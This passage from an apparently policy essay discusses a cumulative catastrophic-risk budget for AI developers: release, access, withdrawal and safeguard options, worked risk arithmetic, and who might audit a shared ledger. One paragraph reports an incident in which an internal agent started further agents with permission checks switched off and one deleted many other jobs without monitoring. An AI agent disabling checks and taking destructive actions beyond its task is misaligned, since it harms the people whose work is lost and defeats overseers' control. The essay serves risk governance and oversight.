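Stopping new releases does little to preserve the budget. After sixteen quarters, the invented developer has used 0.90% of its 1% budget, and its models carry a yearly risk of 0.418%. The budget will run out in about 80 days if the developer makes the next release and in about 88 days if it stops, because the models already in use account for nearly all of the risk. To make the last 0.10% cover the remaining six years, the developer would have to cut its yearly risk by 96%, to 0.017%.

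| Response | Models on the developer's servers | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Stop releases | No reduction | No reduction |
| Restrict access | Less misuse, little change in loss of control | No reduction |
| Withdraw models | Removes their risk, unless users move to a worse model | No reduction |
| Add safeguards | Less risk while the safeguards work | Hardly any, since users can remove them |

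**Restricting access.** Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking ability, and released the same weights to the public as Fable 5, with more extensive filters. No threshold required these restrictions. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The cyber calculation showed that vetting customers does least against the most skilled attackers.

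Keeping a model inside the company also leaves some risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. No monitoring had covered the agents, so it could not confirm its belief that the deletion was a mistake.

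**Withdrawing models.** Withdrawing the oldest model, the natural choice, can raise the total risk if that model is also the safest. Suppose a developer runs three models with equal numbers of users and yearly risks of 0.05%, 0.10% and 0.15%, for a total of 0.30%. If it withdraws the safest and all its users move to the riskiest, that model's use and risk both double, and the total rises to 0.40%. Withdrawing the riskiest and moving its users to the safest would cut the total to 0.20%. If someone has stolen a model's weights, withdrawing it doesn't remove its risk. Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop the best-equipped state attackers, and the company says no developer's are.

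**Adding safeguards.** New safeguards let the developer keep serving customers, but they have to keep working. The Next Web reported that Anthropic left its biological filters off its contractors' traffic for eleven months, a lapse that covered about 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A board can count such a lapse toward cumulative risk only if the developer keeps records that do not depend on the safeguard itself.

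Once a model's weights are published, the remaining way to limit its harm is to make potential targets harder to attack. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme with other organisations to secure critical software, is one such effort. It would reduce the harm from any model, including those from developers who don't take part in a risk budget.

Because every response takes time, the board has to act before the budget is used up. Suppose customers need six months to move off a model before the developer can withdraw it. At its hazard in the fifteenth quarter, the invented developer would use about 0.19% in that time. It has 0.21% left at the end of that quarter, so it must begin the withdrawal then. If it waits another quarter to begin, it will exceed the budget before the withdrawal is complete.

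The board can get an earlier warning by comparing the current yearly risk with the remaining budget divided by the remaining years. For the developer, both figures start at 0.10%. Its first release raises the yearly risk to 0.11%, above the average the budget allows. The board can still approve the release, but it would know from the first quarter that it needed a plan to bring the risk back down.

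### Who could keep the account

Dividing a budget among developers requires a common ledger, and each developer has a reason to understate the risk of its own models. For every model, the ledger would need to record the release date, the risk estimate, who made the estimate and by what method, the safeguards and any periods when they failed, and whether the weights are public. It would also need to record the version of the rule in force at the time.

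Governments already receive some of this information. The EU's AI Office gets each signatory's framework and updates, so it could now calculate the rate of unannounced changes for every signatory, as Zhu notes. SB 53 requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund compare to Anthropic's risk reports. No authority is responsible for adding up the developers' risks.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It covers which companies the rules should apply to, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and it concludes that California needs stronger capacity for evaluating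 models. A ledger-keeper could build on this checking of each company's claims, but would also need estimates made by a common method and the authority to refuse an entry.

Illinois will require more checking. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The value of the audits will depend on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks a developer's conduct against the current text of its framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline, as Zhu points out. A developer could weaken a commitment in March and pass the audit in December. Auditors would need the earlier versions of the framework, and for a cumulative risk budget they would also have to check the risk estimates.

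Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review explicitly does not cover the outcomes. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

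Voluntary reviews can still set a useful standard for record-keeping. When Anthropic planned changes to its February report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept the original verdict.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. It finds that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. A ledger needs nearly continuous verification, because a model uses some of the budget every day and a yearly audit could reveal an overrun months late.

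No government can require entries from every developer, and COSPAR's ledger was less reliable when Soviet missions did not follow its assumptions. The keeper should not record an absent developer's risk as zero. If the developer has published its weights, the keeper can download and test them, estimate their risk and add it to the total without the developer's cooperation. For closed models, the keeper would have to rely on outside access to the service and allow a wide margin for error.
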